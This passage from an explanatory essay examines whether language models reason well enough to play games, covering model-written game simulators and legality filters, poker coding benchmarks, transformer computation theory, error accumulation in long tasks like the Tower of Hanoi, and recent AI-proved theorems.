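| Tic-tac-toe | 5 wins, 195 draws | 0 |
| Connect Four | 200 wins | 3 |
| Backgammon | 200 wins | 200 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe* | 182 wins, 17 losses, 1 draw | 0 |
| Generalised chess* | 200 wins | 189 |
| Bargaining | 8.9 points on average, to Gemini's 4.0 | 1 |
| Leduc poker | 0.8 chips won per game | 0 |
| Gin rummy | 199 wins, 1 loss | 199 |
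| Quadranto* | 166 wins, 26 losses, 8 draws | 16 |
| Hand of War* | 68 wins, 118 losses, 14 draws | 16 |

Lehrach and colleagues conclude that their method beats or matches Gemini in nine of the ten games. In three of those nine, backgammon, generalised chess and gin rummy, the results are almost entirely forfeits. The software didn't show players which moves were legal, and the notation for backgammon moves was awkward. These results show that Gemini often failed to produce a valid move, but they provide almost no evidence about how well it plans.

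The strongest evidence of better play comes from Connect Four, generalised tic-tac-toe (four in a row on a 6 by 6 board), Quadranto and Bargaining, where forfeits were rare or made little difference. The Leduc results varied too much from game to game to be conclusive.

Gemini did surprisingly badly at Quadranto, losing 166 games to the search program, while a player that moved at random lost only 58. Gemini may have gone looking for its opponent, which is dangerous because a player who moves next to the other can be caught. With the simpler inference function, the program's record against Gemini fell to 95 wins and 94 losses. Worse inference doesn't seem to explain the drop, since that version did no worse than the other against a search program that had the true rules, and both versions passed about 99% of a separate set of inference tests.

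Later work reproduced the Connect Four result with newer models. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), search using a simulator written by a GPT model beat the same model choosing its own moves 29–1. But the model's moves cost at most half a cent per game, so it can't have reasoned at much length.

### Where the code fails

Gin rummy was too complicated for Gemini to code. Scoring at the end of a round has several stages, in which players lay down sets of cards, add cards to each other's sets and compare what is left. After 500 calls, the simulators passed only 78% of their tests on average, and the inference functions passed 59%. The program forfeited 94% of its games against search with the true rules, and it beat Gemini only because Gemini nearly always made an illegal move first.

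In that experiment, the recorded games included the cards each player couldn't see. When those cards were left out, the inference functions for gin rummy passed only 6% of their tests. Leaving them out did much less harm in other games. The Quadranto program still beat Gemini in 140 of 200 games, and the Hand of War program improved enough to win more games than it lost.

Hand of War is a card game in which each player picks one of three cards and the higher card wins. In the original experiment, the program lost 118 games, 50 of them by forfeit, so faulty code explains much of its poor result. Without any forfeits, it would still have trailed Gemini 52–68.

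A program can also play badly with a simulator that passes nearly every test. The backgammon simulators predicted 99.93% of moves in new games correctly, yet the program lost 185 of 200 games to the same search using the true rules. Lehrach and colleagues describe the two as similarly good in all the games without hidden information, which matches their results for the other four games but not for backgammon.

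Aguilar Martín shows how much a small error in a simulator can weaken play. The experiment adds a tiebreak to the generalised chess game, deciding games that reach the move limit by the material each side has left. This rule decides about 2.5% of random games but roughly half of the games between search programs, because those programs survive long enough to reach the limit. A simulator without the rule can pass every test and be more than 98% accurate on the positions the search visits. In 4,800 games against search with the true rules, search using this simulator scored 40.4%, compared with 49.5% for a program that included the rule.

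The chance that N random test games all miss a rule is

(1 − r)^N

where r is the share of random games in which the rule comes up. With r = 2.5% and five test games, the number Lehrach and colleagues used, the chance is 88%. With 100 games, it falls to 8%. Multiplying this by the 9.1 points the missing rule costs gives the expected damage, which is about 8 points with five games and less than 1 with 100.

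Testing on more games would catch the error, but Aguilar Martín found that it didn't help the models correct it. The models accurately translated the described rules into code. When the description left out the tiebreak, they failed to work it out from examples, even examples focused on the positions where it mattered. Completing the description fixed the problem. This failure to infer a missing rule may be specific to these GPT-5-generation models or to learning from recorded games. In ARC-AGI-3, models worked out rules that nobody had described, but they could test their guesses by trying actions.

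Another remedy is to include better players in the test games. In a small game built to expose faulty inference, a program passed 8,156 checks on random games and then lost every real game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with one played by a competent search program revealed the fault. This remedy only works if someone already has a competent player with the correct rules.

Other researchers are trying to make simulators easier to produce. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained a model of only 3 billion parameters to write simulators without a long repair process. The model improved with training, but games with hidden information remained hard. *Mind-Studio* (2026) also builds simulators for games with hidden information, using at most three rounds of repair.

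### Filtering out illegal moves

If illegal moves are the main problem, a model can write just a legality check instead of a whole simulator. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, report that illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition on Game Arena. They had the same model write a function that checks whether a move is legal. During a game, the function checks each move the model proposes. If it rejects the move, the model gets a warning and tries again.

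The model improved each function using feedback on moves the game had rejected. This took 14.5 rounds on average, but 64 for chess. The finished functions allowed no illegal moves in test runs of 145 text-based games.

With this filter, Flash won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%, across 16 two-player games. The filter doesn't judge how good a move is, so the strategy came entirely from Flash. But Pro had no filter, and some of its losses may have been forfeits. Giving Pro the same filter would show which model chose better moves.

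Lou and colleagues then had Flash write programs that chose every move in 16 single-player games, so the model itself took no part in play. Flash revised the programs using the rewards they earned. The table gives the average reward, where 1 is the maximum.

| Player | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Program written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 0.844 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the legality filter | 0.745 |
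| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 0.635 |

The program's lead over GPT-5.2 with high reasoning is too small to mean much. GPT-5.2 played each game only five times, and beat the program's results in five games and fell short in three. The gain over Flash's own play is much larger, but came partly from practice, since the program had an average of 89 rounds of revision on games that GPT-5.2 played without any. The GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640, while running the program costs almost nothing.

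The researchers didn't try this with two-player games. They explain that playing against an opponent often requires a search like MCTS during the game, and the model would then need to write a simulator as well.

### Husky Hold'em Bench

Poker seems a good test of whether models can write a complete player for a game with chance, hidden cards and opponents. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues asked leading models to write poker programs and improve them over five stages. The programs then played in a six-player tournament, and Claude 4 Sonnet's program won. The best models' programs tended to play a balanced or aggressive style, while those by weaker models were more defensive. According to the project's documentation, *huskyholdem bench*, each contest lasts 1,000 hands and programs are scored by the money they win.

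This ranks the models by the poker programs they write, but it doesn't show whether any of the programs plays well. The published summary mentions no solver or expert-written program among the opponents. A program can also rank highly by taking money from the worst players, as Grok 4 did in Game Arena. Luck has a large effect over 1,000 hands. Kumar and colleagues reduce it by averaging over several trials, but they don't mention a correction for luck such as AIVAT.

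The benchmark also doesn't compare a model's program with the same model playing hand by hand, so it can't show whether writing code improves a model's poker.

These tests would be easy to add. A poker program written by a language model can play hundreds of thousands of hands against GTO Wizard AI or Slumbot without calling the model during play. Its exploitability would also be much easier to estimate than a prompted LLM's, because a tester can quickly run it with every possible hand.

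*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) used Husky's poker engine in a different contest, where two models' programs play 15 rounds and each model can revise its program between rounds. GPT-5 came first in poker, and Claude Sonnet 4, whose program had won the Husky tournament, came fifth of eight. Their ratings imply that GPT-5 would win about 89% of its matches against Claude Sonnet 4. The two contests differ in format and may have had different entrants, so neither ranking reliably shows which model writes the best poker program.

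#### Learning from defeats

Revising a program between rounds also tests opponent modelling, because the record of each round shows how the opponent plays. In *CodeClash*, most models used these records badly. In more than 65% of its rounds, each model except the two Claude Sonnets made changes that were not justified by anything it had looked at. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 tested their changes in only about one round in five. A GPT-5 judge produced these figures, which the researchers checked against human ratings of 100 cases.

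Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of rounds overall but fewer than a third of the rounds after a loss. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to adapt, but part of the drop must come from stronger opponents, since a model that has just lost is more likely than usual to be facing one.

Slightly newer models did better in *LLM Skirmish* (2026), where they wrote scripts for a real-time strategy game. Four of the five models wrote better scripts after seeing earlier results, and Claude Opus 4.5's average win rate rose by 20 points between the first round and the fifth. Gemini 3 Pro's win rate fell from 70% in the first round to 15% afterwards, possibly because it filled its context with old match records. The scripts played only each other, so the results don't show how close any model came to expert play.

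*CodeClash* made that comparison, but for two games other than poker. It ranked programs written by people and had models try to beat them one after another. No model beat them all in either game.

### Whose skill is it?

The case for crediting the model is that it did a programmer's work. In Connect Four and generalised chess, search did about as well with Gemini's simulators as with the true rules. Gemini needed an average of two calls for Connect Four and about five for generalised chess, a game it had never seen. If a general model can build a specialist that quickly, people no longer have to build one for each new task. Lehrach and colleagues also used the generated simulators for RL, training policies in them for 10 million steps. Most of these policies beat or matched Gemini, but the Connect Four policies lost all 200 games to the search version.

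But the same comparison with the true rules also supports the case for search. If search plays equally well whoever wrote the simulator, the strong play comes from the search. Gemini lost every game of Connect Four without search, and the researchers supplied the search themselves. Flash's programs for single-player games are closer to unaided work because the model wrote everything that chose the moves, but it had feedback from many rounds of practice.

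These systems are therefore good evidence that a model can write a specialist game-playing program, but not that it can do the program's calculations in words. The PokéAgent organisers' claim was about what models do "from prompts alone", so a model that needs a Python search to win at Connect Four is consistent with that claim. The winning entry in the Emerald race divided the work similarly, with an LLM writing scripts and a fast network carrying them out.

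The approach also suits some games much better than others. It needs rules that are complete and short enough to code. Connect Four has a handful, while a Pokémon simulator has to cover hundreds of moves, items and abilities, and the tests could miss a rare one. The simulator also has to be fast enough to run thousands of times per turn, and generated Python is far slower than an engine like Stockfish. The cost is low, at about $2 for all of Aguilar Martín's experiments. But the model needs time to write and repair the code before play starts, so the approach doesn't help a player who has to start a new game immediately.

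In games with hidden information, the tests for inference functions check only that a hidden position is possible, not that it is likely, and faster code wouldn't fix this. One of Gemini's programs for Bargaining, where players divide items that each values differently, always assumed that the opponent valued the three kinds of item at 3, 3 and 4. It passed every test because no test compared that guess with the opponent's real values.

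Lehrach and colleagues assume that an opponent is equally likely to take any legal action. In the earlier poker example, the opponent bet strong hands more often than weak ones, so a bet raised the chance of a strong hand from 50% to 80%. A program that follows the assumption exactly would leave the chance at 50%. To do better, the model would have to write a second program that predicts how the opponent plays.

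## Arguments about what text reasoning can compute

Gemini 2.5 Pro could write a simulator for Connect Four, but it lost all 200 games to a search that used such a simulator. These losses may be due to the particular model or harness, so they can't establish that text will always be the wrong medium for precise calculation, although a supporter of the PokéAgent organisers could read them that way. The general claim depends on how much a Transformer can compute, how reliably it does so and how many resources it needs.

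### Answering at once or writing first

A Transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes the whole input in parallel, so a longer input means more work per layer but no more layers. The fixed number of layers is a problem when each step of a task depends on the one before. Suppose a model is given a list of rearrangements of five cups and has to work out their final order. A person would follow the cups through one rearrangement at a time, but a model that answers immediately has the same number of layers for 1,000 rearrangements as for ten.

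Written reasoning adds stages of computation, because each token the model writes becomes input for another pass through the layers. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much this adds for an input of n tokens.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a Transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve (the class TC⁰) |
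| About log n | Slightly more, at most |
| About n | Also any process with a fixed set of states, such as the cups |
| About n² | Also whether a route exists through a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Finding a shortest path across a map and applying Bayes' rule to a list of possible poker hands can both be done in polynomial time.

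The limits in the first two rows depend on assumptions that most experts believe but nobody has proved. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, point out that TC⁰ and P could be the same class, in which case answering at once would be no handicap in principle. In 2026, AI systems refuted another widely held assumption about which problems are hard, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports being 95% confident afterwards that P differs from NP, down from 97%.

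Experiments so far fit the theory. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers on a problem equivalent to the cups, with 60 possible rearrangements. Models that wrote down the running order solved lists of every length tested, up to 128. When the researchers erased that writing before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance, or one in 60. Models that had never learned to write the steps did well only on short lists, though adding layers let them handle somewhat longer ones. On competition mathematics, erasing the reasoning of larger open models lowered their scores by 52 to 82 percentage points.

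It is therefore risky to judge LLMs by players that write very little, such as the ones that used nine tokens per turn in Pokémon. But some games may not need written steps. The theory concerns inputs that can grow without limit, while a chessboard always has 64 squares, and specialised Transformers play strong chess in a single pass.

The theory also assumes ideal parameters, which training may never find. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that relating these results to trained models is a central challenge. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, studied part of that problem by testing whether a network can learn to do the work of a search by itself. One of their tasks was a small version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box through a maze. A tiny Transformer suggested moves, and A* used them to search for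 a solution. The researchers then trained a second Transformer of the same size on records of these searches.

The second network never matched the search, even with more data or longer training, but larger networks did. In a separate arithmetic task, a network that learned to write out more steps also caught up with a search. Results were similar for a real language model on competition mathematics. A harness that called Qwen3-1.7B 85 times per problem scored 43.6%, while the same model trained on the harness's records levelled off near 36%. A model with 4 billion parameters closed that gap. A harness can therefore do work that exceeds a given model's capacity, but that capacity isn't fixed for language models in general.

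There is probably a limit in principle on what a model can compute when it has to answer at once. The theory gives no such limit on the calculations these games require if the model can write first, though training and computing costs may still be obstacles.

### When one wrong step ruins the rest

A model may know how to do a long calculation and still slip somewhere along the way. If each step is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of getting n steps right in a row is pⁿ. With 99.9% accuracy and 1,000 steps, that is

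0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so the model would fail nearly two times in three. Some researchers have treated this as a fundamental flaw. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, cite a 2023 slide by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", which makes similar assumptions.

The same formula also gives grounds for optimism. A model with accuracy p per step has an even chance of completing a task of about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so an improvement of less than one percentage point lets the model handle tasks ten times as long.

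Checking helps even more. One method is to ask for each step repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and repeats the step until one answer leads by two votes, about one step in a million goes wrong, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error rises from 37% to 99.9%. But voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model chooses the same wrong move 60% of the time, voting will make it choose that move more often.

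Games also limit how far some errors can spread. After each turn, the software normally gives the player the true position, so a model that loses track of the board while thinking about one move can start afresh on the next. Its bad moves and any false notes it has kept still affect later play.

#### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known evidence that reasoning models collapse on long tasks comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple paper that tested them on puzzles of adjustable length. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

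The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero with more disks. As they approached that point, they began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, although they had plenty left. Giving them the solution algorithm barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

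*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, attributes the failures to the test. At about ten tokens per move, a full list of moves for the 13-disk Tower of Hanoi needs more than 64,000 tokens, and some models wrote that they were stopping to avoid a very long answer. Lawsen also found that several models could write a correct program for 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens. In River Crossing, another of Apple's puzzles, the versions with six or more pairs of people had no solution because the boat held only three people.

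Lawsen was right that some versions of River Crossing were unsolvable, and Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped them, along with towers of more than 12 disks. But the output limit doesn't explain the failures at eight disks, where the whole list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens and the first error typically came around move 40. Writing a well-known program, which is level 3 help, doesn't show that the model can carry out the steps itself.

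In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that it did not need to write long answers. It still struggled with Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks. In River Crossing, it reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but did worst with five pairs and a boat for three. The five-pair version has a much shorter solution but very few safe ways to cross. Length alone was therefore a poor guide to difficulty, and the model seems to have had more trouble finding one of a few safe sequences than writing out a long one.

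#### A million steps without an error

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that didn't require them to find a solution. They gave the models a list of words, each with a number, and told them which numbers to add. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean roughly one error per 10,000 steps. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't add more than six numbers without written reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, could add more than 100.

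Models that answered without reasoning made more mistakes once the conversation contained wrong answers, and larger models were no more resistant. The Qwen3 models didn't have this problem when they reasoned before each answer. Sinha and colleagues describe their results as observations about current LLMs, not as inherent properties of Transformers.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues returned to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap model that doesn't reason at length. Each call supplied the general strategy and the current position, and the model returned one move and the resulting position. The software accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead. It discarded any reply longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since both were signs of confusion.

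The system made every move correctly. The model got about one reply in 1,000 wrong, so without the votes its chance of a perfect run would have been about one in 10⁴⁵⁶. Apple had supplied the algorithm but asked for the whole solution in one reply, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had split up the task without voting. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the algorithm, split up the task and used voting, so their result doesn't show how much each measure mattered.

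Every step in this task had one right answer, which followed from a strategy the researchers had supplied. A vote can correct occasional errors in such a task, but it can't help a poker player who consistently misjudges how often an opponent bluffs.

Error accumulation is a limit of current training. Models improved at long tasks when they learned to reason before answering. A simple harness removed the remaining errors from a task 500 times as long as GPT-5's sums.

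### The price of searching in words

Waiting for a three-vote lead requires at least three replies per step, and searching through text already takes a lot of computation. The table extends the earlier chess example to longer searches, again with 30 moves in every position and the best moves examined first. It assumes that a model needs ten tokens to describe and judge a position and writes 1,000 tokens per second. The engine is assumed to score one million positions per second, the low end of the "millions" that Kelly gives for Stockfish.

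| Moves ahead for each side | Positions | Tokens | Model's time | Engine's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,799 | 18,000 | 18 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| 3 | 53,999 | 540,000 | 9 minutes | 0.05 seconds |
| 4 | 1,619,999 | 16 million | 4.5 hours | 1.6 seconds |

The model's speed is a guess, but even if it is wrong by a factor of ten, the engine is at least 1,000 times as fast as the model. Searching two moves ahead would take slightly more text than Gemini 4 Carbon writes per chess move. The next deeper search wouldn't fit in a context window of 256,000 tokens, Kolaitis and Sengupta's example size. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves say that running a large Transformer for a polynomial number of steps is "likely intractable in practice".

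Language models don't have to search this way, as Gemini 4 Carbon's roughly master-strength play shows. But if a model and an engine judge positions equally well, the engine can check far more of them in the same time.

A time limit makes this worse, as it did for LLMs in Pokémon battles. A Transformer is fastest when it answers at once, but that is also when it can do the least step-by-step calculation. He and colleagues discuss Jev, the fast model that finished Pokémon Red with coaching, as an example of a model that works in one pass.

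This limit comes from the amount of computing required, and it will probably last in games with a fast simulator, because cheaper and faster computing would help the engine as well as the model. It matters much less when a model has time to write a search program before play starts, or when a game is so unfamiliar that nobody has a simulator for it.

### What the new theorems prove about games

Language models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which is strong evidence that they can reason precisely in text. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, written VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own later that day. Aaronson explains that the conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Circuits that only add and multiply can compute the determinant efficiently,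 but the proofs show that no such circuit of polynomial size can compute the permanent. Anthropic had already proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis.

On the same day, Khanna, Putterman and Song posted an algorithm that finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network, in time proportional to the network's size. Aaronson quotes their statement that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers verified and simplified those ideas.

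A single false step can invalidate a proof, so these results are strong evidence against the claim that language models have a general inability to reason exactly. They also make it very hard to argue that a model's long chains of reasoning must fail because of errors.

But finding a proof differs from playing a game in ways that favour the models. The proofs of Valiant's conjecture came with code for Lean, a program that checks every step. With such a checker, a system can try many approaches and keep the one that works. A poker player gets one attempt at each decision and may never learn whether it was right, since a good call often loses. Finding a proof also has no time limit, and the algorithm came from GPT-6.2 Astra's "Ultra" and "Max" effort settings.

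Games often require quick numerical judgements, such as whether a position gives a 48% or a 52% chance of winning, and the proofs don't test this skill. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model behind the network algorithm, rates more than 200 points below Gemini 4 Carbon at chess and lost all 11 of its recorded Slay the Spire runs at the hardest setting. The comparison is loose because the versions differ, but skill at research mathematics doesn't seem to make a model an expert player.

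That shortfall also looks like a limit of current training. Metamon and the chess networks are Transformers that each learned fast, accurate judgement from millions of examples of a single game, and no theorem rules out a general model learning to judge as well.
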